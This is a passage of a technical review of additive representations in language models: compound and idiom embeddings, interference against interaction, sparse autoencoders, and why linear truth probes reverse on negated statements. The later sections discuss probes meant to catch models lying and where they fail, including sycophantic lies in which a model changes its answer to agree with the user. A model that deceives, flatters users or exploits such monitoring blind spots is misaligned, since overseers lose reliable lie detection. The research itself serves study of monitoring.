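Entry-by-entry multiplication fails because it loses the signs. If both words' vectors have a large negative number in the same position, the product there is positive, and the prediction points the wrong way. One such shared entry could explain BERT's score of −0.610.

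BERT has the highest cosine for simple addition, but Nagar and colleagues count it as the one model that fails. BERT's embeddings of unrelated compounds are also very similar, much as Guo and colleagues found when they tested it on sentences. Nagar and colleagues therefore compared the cosines in the table with those for random pairs of compounds, such as "bookstore" and "seashell", using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Under simple addition, BERT scored 0.289 and the other models scored 0.819 to 0.829.

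That comparison separates BERT from the rest but can't be used to rank the other methods. Apart from multiplication, every method scored between 0.818 and 0.831 on the newer models. If the researchers calculated the score as a square root with natural logarithms, as some common software does by default, these scores are all close to the maximum of about 0.833.

The test is also easy to pass, because random pairs usually have no word in common, while the sum for "bookstore" is made from "book" and "store". An embedding that mostly recorded which words or word pieces were in the text would pass easily. A harder test would check whether "book" plus "store" is closer to "bookstore" than to other compounds containing "book" or "store".

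Nagar and colleagues also invented 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough" and "widowrise". Simple addition predicted Mistral's embeddings of these slightly better than those of the real compounds, with a cosine of 0.862 against 0.854. They conclude that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training data. But they didn't test an untrained model, and a trained one could be applying a rule it learned to new words. Some of the real compounds, such as "hotdog" and "hamstring", have idiomatic meanings, while the invented ones have none. The small difference therefore suggests that idiomatic meanings don't cause large errors, or that LADEC has few idiomatic compounds.

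Their third dataset pairs 25 adjectives with 25 nouns, all meant literally, as in "red ball" or "metal papaya". The cosines were 0.921 for Google, 0.893 for Mistral and 0.703 for OpenAI. In Google's and Mistral's models, the sum of "red" and "ball" was closer to "red ball" than "color of ball is red" was. That phrase means nearly the same thing as "red ball", so the embeddings evidently depend on wording as well as meaning.

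### Shared words or literal meaning?

The evidence suggests that additivity error mostly measures shared words and other surface features, though literal meaning contributes weakly in newer models. If it mainly measured how far a phrase departs from its literal meaning, it should be low for "climate change" and high for "silver bullet".

In 2020, Yu and Ettinger compared the similarity of phrase vectors with people's ratings for 3,345 pairs of phrases. In 410 of these, the second phrase was the first one reversed. People rated the similarity of "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.81, but that of "law school" and "school law" at only 0.38. A plain sum gives both phrases in such a pair the same vector because they share the same words, so it can't distinguish pairs with similar meanings from pairs with different ones.

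Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2024), in *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models*, report a correlation with people's ratings of about 0.6 for the full set and 0.2 for the reversed pairs. A narrower range of ratings among the reversed pairs could explain some of that drop, but a second test supports the same conclusion. Yu and Ettinger trained classifiers to recognise paraphrases when every pair, paraphrase or not, had exactly half its words in common. The classifiers reached about 60% accuracy at best, compared with 50% for guessing.

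Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, measured additivity error directly. They took 823,000 phrases from a collection of parsed text, split each into two parts and encoded the parts separately. The best prediction of the whole phrase's vector was usually a weighted sum of the two parts' vectors plus a constant vector, which corresponds to the baseline in the additive formula. For RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two relatives of BERT, even a plain sum had a cosine above 0.99 with the phrase's actual vector. This is weak evidence of additivity, because nearly all of these models' embeddings are alike.

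Liu and Neubig matched each idiom with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, such as "Devil's advocate" with "Baker's town", so that frequency could not serve as a proxy for literal meaning. Three people then rated about 1,000 phrases from "not compositional" to "fully compositional". The correlation between the models' additivity and people's ratings ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. When the matched phrase was more literal than the idiom, the best model gave the idiom the larger error only 60% of the time.

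Some errors were related to surface features instead. When Liu and Neubig averaged the activations over all the tokens, longer phrases were more additive, though people's ratings showed no such trend. RoBERTa's vector for "noble gas" was closer to "noble" than to "gas".

Nagar and colleagues found a somewhat better match in newer models. For each compound in LADEC, they compared the cosine from simple addition with people's ratings of how predictable the compound's meaning is from its parts. The correlation was 0.28 for Google, 0.23 for OpenAI, 0.22 for Mistral and −0.11 for BERT. A separate set of ratings covering fewer compounds gave 0.39, 0.34, 0.26 and −0.05. Nagar and colleagues take these results as confirmation that opaque compounds such as "bluetooth" are further from the sum of their parts. The tendency exists, but a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation,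 so being close to the sum is poor evidence that a particular compound is literal. The correlations may also be higher than in 2022 because of the dataset, since the compounds weren't matched for frequency.

These tests encoded the parts separately. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024), He, Garcia and colleagues instead averaged the activations at a compound's words inside a sentence, so the words' representations could reflect the idiomatic meaning. They replaced each of 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds with various alternatives. For "eager beaver", "hardworking person" preserves the meaning, while "restless rodent" replaces each word separately with one related in meaning.

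A good representation should put a compound close to its true synonym whether or not it is an idiom. The word-by-word version should be close only if the compound is literal. The table shows how the similarity to each replacement correlated with people's ratings of literalness for English compounds in natural sentences:

| Replacement | Good representation | Word2vec | BERT | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
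| True synonym | about 0 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Word-by-word synonyms | high | not significant | −0.40 | 0.29 |

In all three models, literal compounds were closer to their synonyms than idioms were to theirs. Shared words could contribute to this, since "insurance policy" shares a word with its synonym "insurance plan", while a true synonym for an idiom is less likely to reuse its words. BERT's −0.40 is in the wrong direction, but it probably has little to do with meaning, because random replacements gave −0.58. LLaMA 2 came closest to the right pattern, though not very close. When He and colleagues compared whole sentences, even those with a random replacement were highly similar. Similarity also rose with sentence length, because longer sentences had more words in common.

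Mi and colleagues (2026) tested whether BERT-like models can distinguish idioms like "spill the beans" from ones like "kick the bucket". They masked an idiom's words one at a time and measured how much this changed the sentence's similarity to a paraphrase. Across many combinations of model, layer and measure, the resulting score had a correlation of at most 0.24 with people's ratings of 90 idioms. People also disagree about these ratings, so no model could match them very well. In a 1994 study that Mi and colleagues cite, fewer than half the idioms received consistent judgements.

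In one version of BERT, more common idioms had lower scores. This would make sense if the model stored familiar phrases as wholes, but the other versions showed no significant effect of frequency. Mi and colleagues also tracked idioms through the training of two OLMo models. As training went on, frequency, predictability and this score had less influence on how closely an idiom matched its paraphrase.

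Models may still have information about which phrases are idioms. Miletić and Schulte im Walde report that in earlier work they compared compounds with the surrounding text, using BERT's early layers, and predicted people's ratings of the compounds with a correlation of 0.71. The experiments on Gemma and Llama also found the figurative meaning in the early layers, whereas He and colleagues averaged the last four.

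## Is the cause crowded directions or real interaction?

A model may handle "red" and "square" correctly on their own but make errors on a red square. One possible cause is interference between overlapping concept vectors, which can occur even when the activation is an exact sum of those vectors. Another is interaction, where the network computes something that depends on the combination of concepts. The errors can look the same in the model's output, but they need different remedies.

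### A crowded sum and a real interaction

Suppose the vector for "red" is (1, 0), the vector for "square" is (0.3, 0.954), and the baseline is zero. Both vectors have length one, and their cosine is 0.3. We read each concept by taking the inner product of the activation with that concept's own vector:

| Input | Activation | Reading for red | Reading for square |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
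| red only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.3 |
| square only | (0.3, 0.954) | 0.3 | 1 |
| both | (1.3, 0.954) | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Each reading is 0.3 too high whenever the other concept is present. With a threshold of 0.5 this causes no false detections, but two other concepts that each overlap with red by 0.3 would together raise the reading for red to 0.6, and we would detect red when it is absent. The activations are still exactly additive, because the activation for a red square is the sum of the activations for red alone and square alone. All the error comes from the decoder, and corrected weights remove it, as they did for the additive network in the first section. Here the weights (1, −0.31) return 1 when red is present and 0 when it isn't.

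Now suppose the vectors for red and square are perpendicular, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the third number is the output of a rectified unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its input is red + square − 1, where each concept counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, so its output is positive only when both are present. The activation for a red square is then (1, 1, 1) instead of the sum of the two vectors, (1, 1, 0), and the interaction term is (0, 0, 1). Both concepts can be read perfectly, but the interaction can't be detected from the angle between their vectors.

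The interaction term therefore distinguishes the two cases. It is zero in the crowded network, however much the vectors overlap, and nonzero in the other network, even though its vectors don't overlap at all. A second test is to try a better decoder. If it removes the errors on new combinations, interference caused them.

Both tests have to use the activations themselves, because interference in one layer can become an interaction in the next. We therefore can't tell from a model's behaviour alone whether an interaction began as interference. For example, suppose a later rectified unit takes the readings for red in the table and subtracts a threshold of 0.5. Its outputs are 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.8, which have an interaction of 0.3.

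A network can also compute real interactions and store the results in crowded directions. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes how a layer could work out, for every pair of concepts, whether both are present. The obvious way takes one rectified unit per pair, or 499,500 units for 1,000 concepts. If few concepts are active at a time, the layer needs far fewer units because each can serve many pairs. Each unit responds when at least two concepts from a random subset are active, and averaging the units whose subsets contain both "red" and "square" gives roughly the right answer for that pair. With m concepts, the number of units then grows roughly as m^(2/3). The averages contain errors because each unit also responds to other pairs.

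### Predicting failures from angles

If interference causes errors, a model should fail more often on concepts whose vectors overlap more. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this prediction without running the model on the combinations first. They define *compositional interference* (CI) as

CI = maxᵢ (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

where a₁ to aₙ are the vectors for the n concepts that matter to a task. In words, add up each concept's absolute cosines with the others, divide by n, and take the largest result. If three concepts have cosines of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 with one another, the largest sum is 0.5 and CI is about 0.17. For two concepts, CI is half the absolute cosine.

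An ideal decoder could correct for the overlap, as the weights (1, −0.31) did, but Lu and colleagues assume that the model's own decoding is imperfect. Overlap lengthens the combined activation (to 1.61 in the crowded network, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular vectors), so the same small error in the decoder's weights can produce a larger error in its output.

They first trained small transformers on SCAN, a set of artificial commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into action sequences. The training sets contained between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. They computed the vector for each word by averaging its activations across the commands containing it.

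Lu and colleagues next studied two-step questions for language models, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. The vectors were the activations at the end of the separate questions, "author of 1984" and "birth year of George Orwell". The researchers kept only cases where the model answered both separate questions correctly.

In the third test, the model had to give facts in ten languages other than English. The fact's vector came from an English prompt. A set of perpendicular directions estimated from ordinary text represented the language. CI is then close to the average absolute cosine between the fact's vector and those directions.

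In each test, they ranked the combinations from highest to lowest CI and scored how well the ranking put the failures first. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the overall failure rate. For SCAN, the table shows the largest and smallest gains among the networks with enough failures to analyse.

| Test | Model | Ranked by CI | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, largest gain | 12 dimensions, 4% of commands | 0.459 | 0.297 |
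| SCAN, smallest gain | 32 dimensions, 16% of commands | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Two-step questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Two-step questions | OLMo-7B | 0.836 | 0.786 |
| Two-step questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.699 | 0.603 |
| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.419 | 0.219 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.769 | 0.710 |
| Facts in Chinese | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.226 | 0.237 |

CI beats a random order in 29 of the 30 pairs of model and language, so it could help developers decide which test cases to write or which facts to translate. The exception is Qwen on Chinese facts. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese, may retrieve those facts without going through English.

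The effect is modest, though. For individual examples, the reported correlations between CI and a correct answer were never stronger than −0.29, so CI accounts for at most about 8% of the variation. Predictions for whole categories, such as national capitals in Japanese, were less reliable. On held-out facts, higher CI went with significantly lower accuracy in only five of the ten languages.

In 11 of 13 settings on SCAN, CI correlated more strongly with correctness than word frequency or co-occurrence did. Lu and colleagues also trained 75 networks on identical data from different random starting points. In only about 55% of comparisons did a network's own angles predict its failures better than another network's angles. Most of the signal therefore seems to come from something the networks share, such as the training data. The link between angles and errors was weakest for two-word commands,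 where many errors looked like a misapplied operator, such as three jumps for "jump twice".

The two-step result also depends on how the vectors are prepared. Activations cluster by question type, so Lu and colleagues subtracted each cluster's mean before measuring angles. Without this step, the correlation for Llama was +0.18 instead of −0.21. They explain that question types differ in both difficulty and typical overlap, and that higher overlap still went with more failures within each type. That makes sense, but anyone applying the method to a new task has to find suitable clusters first.

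These results don't establish that interference is the cause. By design, Lu and colleagues measured angles only between separate concepts, so they did not compare the activation for a combined question with the sum of its parts. Answering a two-step question also takes more than reading two concepts from one activation, because the answer to one step determines what the next step is about. Similar vectors might be hard to read separately, or they might set off a computation that confuses the steps. Calculating the interaction term for the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

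### Overlap between concepts that never meet

CI can ignore how often concepts occur together because it concerns inputs in which they all do. Across ordinary inputs, frequency matters a great deal. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the *effective interference* between two SAE directions as the product of three quantities:

effective interference = overlap × how often both are active × how strongly

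The overlap is the cosine, and the last factor is the average product of the two strengths when both directions are active. Some invented cases show how the factors trade off:

| Overlap | Active together | Average product of strengths | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% of inputs | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.1% of inputs | 100 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | never | – | 0 |
| −0.3 | 10% of inputs | 1 | −0.03 |

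The top two rows have the same average, but one pair causes frequent small errors and the other causes rare large ones. A positive value means that the combined vector is longer than it would be if the parts were perpendicular. Costa and Tolooshams call positive values *constructive* and negative values *destructive*, but neither word means that the overlap helps or harms the model.

Overlap can be useful, however. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes how concepts that tend to occur together can overlap so that each strengthens the reading of the other. If nearly all red things in the data were square, a reading of 1.3 for red in a red square would do no harm. But squares that aren't red would still read as slightly red, so this kind of overlap does the most harm on unusual combinations. For concepts that rarely occur together, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage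 et al., 2022) found that small networks tend to represent them in opposite directions. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes structural overlap, which reflects real relations in the data, from incidental overlap, which results from lack of space. Forcing all concept vectors apart would remove the structural overlap along with the incidental.

Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs with 16,384 directions, about 40 of them active at a time, on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. During training, the overall overlap between directions rose, but effective interference fell from an early peak. This fits their analysis, in which training mainly pushes apart directions that are active together. Measured by angles alone, interference would have appeared to get worse.

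The SAEs also learned something like the corrected weights (1, −0.31). When an SAE could use separate vectors to read a concept and to rebuild the activation, the rebuilding vectors of concepts that were often active together tended to overlap positively. But each reading vector was nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' rebuilding vectors, so the overlap hardly affected the readings.

Effective interference can't detect interactions, because an SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum. Any interaction the SAE doesn't represent ends up in the reconstruction error, which the measure leaves out. Costa and Tolooshams also caution that the measure describes the SAE's directions, which may not match the model's own concepts, and that it doesn't predict behaviour.

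### Does rectification amplify overlap?

Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, argues that rectified units turn small overlaps into a serious problem. Suppose the reading for an absent concept is 0.3 too high on half the inputs and 0.3 too low on the other half. The errors average zero, but a rectified unit replaces the negative ones with zero, so they no longer cancel and the average rises to 0.15. Zhou calls this a ratchet and argues that the errors build up as more concepts are combined, until absent concepts inevitably become active.

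The argument assumes that concept vectors point in random, independent directions, that the errors follow a normal distribution, and that the network uses exact rectification. If the errors have standard deviation σ, their average after rectification is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. This formula leaves out the threshold, which other parts of the argument assume is high. With a threshold of 3σ, the average output would be about a thousand times smaller.

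Zhou also claims that random variation in how concepts align increases the average error. The proof treats the square root as convex, but it is concave, so this variation reduces the average error. For example, if the variance is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 otherwise, the average standard deviation is 0.97, compared with 1 for a constant variance of 1. Consistently positive alignment would still increase the error. Zhou's formula for the breaking point has no solution for an SAE with eight directions per dimension, which is the kind Zhou tested.

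That test used one trained model, Qwen-VL-Chat, and about 500 SAE directions for properties such as colour and shape in computer-generated scenes. Zhou added up randomly chosen directions and measured how strongly the sum activated other directions after rectification. This spurious activity rose abruptly as Zhou added more directions, and the rise took fewer directions than Zhou's theory predicts for random directions. The result supports the idea that related concepts crowd one another, but Zhou didn't measure whether the model's answers got worse.

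Rectification can also remove interference. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs networks in which rectified units remove small errors completely before the next step. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a small trained network in which output units remove negative interference. In the crowded example, a unit with a threshold of 0.5 outputs zero for a single error of 0.3 but outputs 0.1 when two such errors coincide. Whether rectification helps therefore depends on the size of the combined errors relative to the threshold. Zhou suggests that the wider MLP layers of real models may remove accumulated errors in a similar way.

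### Better decoding or a richer model

If the cause is interference, a better decoder may recover the concepts. Garg and colleagues proved that linear decoders need more dimensions than nonlinear ones, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gap. With a million concepts and 100 active at once, a nonlinear decoder needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000, ignoring constant factors. Many language models have around 4,000 dimensions, which falls between the two estimates.

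They tested this on artificial activations that were exact sums, holding some combinations of concepts out of training. For each activation separately, their decoder searches for a few concept vectors whose weighted sum reproduces it. When the decoder was given the true concept vectors, a classifier using its output was right about 97% of the time on new combinations, even with 10,000 possible concepts. When the method also had to learn the vectors, it scored 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With many more concepts, it scored lower than the probe.

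Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had no consistent advantage over probes at any size. Replacing the SAE's encoder with the search didn't help, because many of the SAE's directions were wrong. So interference is solvable in principle, but finding the right vectors is still hard. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the method scored 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for SAEs. This test didn't hold out any combinations.

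Another remedy is to train the network so that concepts that occur together have perpendicular vectors, as Uselis and colleagues' generalisation theorem requires. Costa and Tolooshams's results suggest focusing on pairs that are often active together.

Neither remedy removes an interaction. Removing one requires a model of the activations that includes terms for combinations of concepts, such as *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026). PolySAE detects concepts as an ordinary SAE does, but when two are active it can also add a vector for the pair, scaled by the product of their strengths. It has similar terms for triples. An ordinary SAE needs a separate direction for "Starbucks", whereas PolySAE can build it from "star", "coffee" and an interaction between them. The pairs share a small set of interaction directions, so the extra terms add only about 3% to the number of parameters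 for GPT-2 Small.

Koromilas and colleagues measured how well the single most relevant direction could classify texts. For one type of SAE, adding interaction terms raised the average score from 67.1% to 77.9% on GPT-2 Small, but only from 67.7% to 68.4% on Gemma 2 2B. The strength of a pair's interaction was almost uncorrelated with how often the two concepts occurred together (0.06), so the added terms don't simply reflect which pairs are frequent. When a language model judged 70,000 of the stronger interactions, 12% clearly matched the expected combined meaning.

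However, the extra terms didn't make the reconstructions consistently more accurate. An ordinary SAE apparently fits the activations about as well by giving some combinations their own directions, so the argument for PolySAE is that its description is more useful.

A pair term can also result from interference. Suppose an SAE reads the crowded network with the simple inner products and sets readings below 0.5 to zero. It rebuilds "red" and "square" perfectly when each is alone. For a red square, it reads both concepts as 1.3 and rebuilds the activation as (1.69, 1.24) instead of the true (1.3, 0.954). A negative pair term would correct this error, even though the network's own interaction term is zero.

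## Do linear probes fail without warning?

A linear probe fails silently when it gives confident wrong answers on new inputs while still doing well on its usual test set. The best-studied case is the *truth probe*, which predicts from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Researchers hope to use such probes to catch models lying. But a truth probe can be almost perfect on statements such as "Paris is in France" and still mislabel nearly every statement containing "not", marking true ones as false and false ones as true.

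### Truth as an exclusive-or

Whether a statement such as "Paris is not in France" is true depends on two things:

| Statement | City and country match? | Negated? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is not in Japan | no | yes | yes |

The statement is true if exactly one of the two middle columns contains "yes". Truth is therefore the exclusive-or of matching and negation, which no linear probe can read from additive activations.

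The reason is the same as for "hot" and "not cold" in the section on negation. The two true statements contain one match, one mismatch, one affirmation and one negation between them, and so do the two false ones. In an additive code, a linear probe therefore gives both pairs the same total score, so it can't put both true statements above its threshold and both false ones below it.

A linear probe can classify at most three of the four statements correctly here. Its AUROC is always exactly 0.5, because whenever it ranks one true statement above a false one, it ranks the other true statement below the other false one.

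A truth direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements therefore needs an interaction term. The network has to compute this term, and language models seem to do so in their middle layers when they combine "not" with the word it negates.

The same proof applies to whether the city matches the country. "Paris is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan" are true, and swapping the countries makes both false. If the activations were just a city vector plus a country vector, a linear probe couldn't separate true from false even among affirmative statements. A probe that works on them shows that the network has already combined the city with the country, unless the wording alone reveals the answer. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked for this by training classifiers on short word sequences instead of activations. These classifiers did little better than chance on most truth datasets.

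### From perfect to perfectly reversed

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish true statements from false ones, using only affirmative statements like "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds.

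An AUROC near 0 means that the early probes still separated true negated statements from false ones, but scored the false ones as more likely to be true.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, had already proposed an explanation. They found two directions along which true and false statements separate. Along the *general* truth direction, true statements lie on the same side whether or not they are negated. Along the *polarity-dependent* direction, true affirmative statements lie on one side and true negated statements on the other. According to the table above, this second direction simply records whether the city and country match. (Poulis and colleagues say that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but polarity alone couldn't distinguish a true affirmative statement from a false one.)

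A small example shows how these two directions produce the reversal. Suppose the first number in an activation represents the match and the second represents the truth. The match is stronger in an early layer, and the truth is stronger in a later one. Training a probe at each layer on the two affirmative statements gives weights of (3, 1) in the early layer and (1, 3) in the later one. A positive score means "true".

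| Statement | True? | Early activation | Early score | Later activation | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | (3, 1) | 10 | (1, 3) | 10 |
| Paris is in Japan | no | (−3, −1) | −10 | (−1, −3) | −10 |
| Paris is not in France | no | (3, −1) | 8 | (1, −3) | −8 |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | (−3, 1) | −8 | (−1, 3) | 8 |

The two probes have identical scores on affirmative statements, so testing them on more affirmative statements can't tell them apart. On negated statements, one is always right and the other is always wrong. The wrong probe is also nearly as confident as before, with scores of 8 instead of 10. The second number in the early activations encodes whether a statement is true, but nothing in the probe's training favored it over the stronger match signal.

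Whether the probe transfers depends only on which of the two signals is stronger, so a gradual change from layer to layer can produce a sudden flip. The measurements by Poulis and colleagues roughly fit this. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more and the polarity-dependent direction was fading. The example would therefore put the flip at about layer 12, just after the reversed layers. The match can only be approximate because real activations are noisy and the two directions may not be perpendicular.

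The same problem can arise when "larger" is replaced with "smaller" in a comparison of two numbers, which reverses its truth just as "not" does. *How High Is 0.6?* rechecked some of other researchers' published truth probes, which had been trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements. The probe for a model with 13 billion parameters scored 0.07, and the probe for a model with 70 billion scored 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5. A classifier given only the wording scored 0.00, presumably because it had learned which pairs of numbers went with "true". The same kind of classifier scored 0.35 when trained on affirmative statements about cities and tested on negated ones. Shared wording alone can therefore completely reverse a classifier's answers, though it seems to explain only part of the reversal for the statements about cities.

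### The probe, the model or the layer?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) gave the first clear report of the problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt an earlier team's truth probes for LLaMA 30B, trained them on affirmative statements about several topics and tested them on a topic left out of training. The probes were right 81–83% of the time on scientific facts, but only 37–41% of the time on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun."

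Levinstein and Herrmann then added more training data, including the affirmative version of every test statement and 550 labelled negations about companies. Accuracy on the negated scientific facts rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes were probably detecting something that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

These probes were small neural networks, so they could in principle have learned an exclusive-or. But training data without negation provide no information about how negation works, and the 550 examples from another topic were apparently not enough for the probes to learn it.

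*Truth is Universal* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It trains a classifier on both polarities to separate the general direction from the polarity-dependent one, and reports about 94% accuracy on simple statements. On more realistic lies by LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 95%, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. When asked whether the general direction might itself be a combination of other features, Bürger agreed that nobody can rule this out without testing many more kinds of text.

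Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, blamed the language models instead of the probes. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5:

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
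| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The type of probe made little difference in the more capable models. Bao and colleagues therefore argue that better models represent truth more consistently, and that simple probes can find the representation when it is consistent.

The criterion is lenient, since an AUROC of 0.51 would count as success. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong and where small differences between topics could change the result. So "4 of 6" may reflect the choice of layer as much as the model.

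The layer can't explain everything, though. Levinstein and Herrmann used the last of LLaMA 30B's 60 layers and two others close to it. If that model worked like Llama-3.1-8B, the general direction should have taken over in those layers, but evidently it didn't.

Training matters as well. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared two base models with versions of them that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. The architecture and the test statements stayed the same. Laubrock reports a sensitivity score from psychology, which converts to the following AUROCs on negated statements:

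| | OLMo 2, base | OLMo 2, fine-tuned | Apertus, base | Apertus, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on affirmative statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Probe trained on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The model's own answers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

In both models, fine-tuning turned a reversed probe into one that worked, and the model's own answers improved too. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already judged every negated statement correctly without fine-tuning.

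The perfect scores in the second row don't establish Laubrock's claim that the base models had combined the fact with the negation but failed to use the result. If every statement in a set is negated, each statement's truth value is the opposite of the match, so a probe can score perfectly by reading the match and reversing the sign, even if the network never combined the fact with the negation. Such a probe would fail on affirmative statements for the same reason that the other probe fails on negated ones. A single probe that worked on a mixture of both would be much better evidence.

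The proposed explanations are more compatible than they seem. A probe trained on one polarity transfers to the other if the truth signal is stronger than the match signal at the probed layer, and their relative strength depends on the model, its training and the layer.

Two statements joined by "and" or "or" are easier. If each statement contributes its own truth score, the sum is highest when both are true and lowest when neither is, so a linear probe can handle "and" and "or" with a threshold suited to each. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements transferred to both kinds of combination in Llama-3.1-8B, though on three topics they did better with "and" than with "or".

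### Other ways to reverse the truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested truth probes on a wider range of material. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of five types of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. They barely beat chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55, on two kinds of lie:

- **Sycophantic lies**, in which the model had changed its original answer to agree with the user.
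- **Expectation-inverted lies**, in which the prompt began "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world".

In the second case, the user expects false statements, so the dataset counts true ones as lies. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of truth, although probes scored above 0.95 on new examples of the type they were trained on. The labels partly explain this reversal, because a probe that detected factual truth perfectly would learn to call true statements lies and would then get every ordinary statement wrong. Honesty in this dataset is again the exclusive-or of two things, whether the statement is true and whether the prompt asks for lies.

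A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model contains several truth directions, from very general to very specific, and that a probe trained on one kind of example usually finds a mixture of them. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that no general direction exists. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues instead that these directions are inherently specific to the task, but its evidence is also poor transfer, which is consistent with both views.

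An instruction can change the truth direction even when it doesn't change a statement's meaning. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the new probe directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones for simple facts, and the old probes did much worse at some layers. They also describe an experiment by Schouten and colleagues in which adding a premise before a statement changed a probe's output for that statement. This isn't necessarily an error, because a premise can change what is true within the text, but it would mislead anyone using the probe to check facts about the world.

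Linear probes can also fail on counting. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" was nearly perfect on lists of two cities, but had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so some of the information was there. With two cities, it is enough to check that both match. With five, the number of matches has to equal the number in the statement. A linear score can't test for this, because if it rises as the number of matches approaches the stated number, it keeps rising when there are too many matches.

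### Exclusive-ors that seem useless

Combining "not" with a fact is useful to a network, but linear probes can also read exclusive-ors for which the network has no apparent use. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses this finding, which Samuel Marks reported in 2024. Marks put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before affirmative and negated statements about cities and gave them to LLaMA-2-13B. A linear probe could detect with almost perfect accuracy whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both.

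The result is less strange if the activations contain a small interaction. Suppose the activation is (0, 0, 0) with neither word, (1, 0, 0) with "Alice" alone, (0, 1, 0) with "not" alone, and (1, 1, 0.1) with both. The interaction term, (0, 0, 0.1), is small, but a probe with weights (1, 1, −20) gives scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is the exclusive-or. When there is little noise, a linear probe can read an exclusive-or from almost any interaction, however small, as long as the interaction's direction is not a combination of the two words' own directions.

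Such interactions could easily arise by accident. An attention head has a fixed amount of attention. If one head helps copy both "Alice" and "not", attending more to one leaves less for the other, so the vector for "Alice" will differ slightly depending on whether "not" is present. Marks repeated the experiment with the model's weights shuffled and rejected the explanation that the exclusive-or appears by chance in any large network. The finding may not hold equally in every model. In another researcher's similar experiment with a different model and dataset, the exclusive-or probe reached at most 75% accuracy, the most that an additive representation allows.

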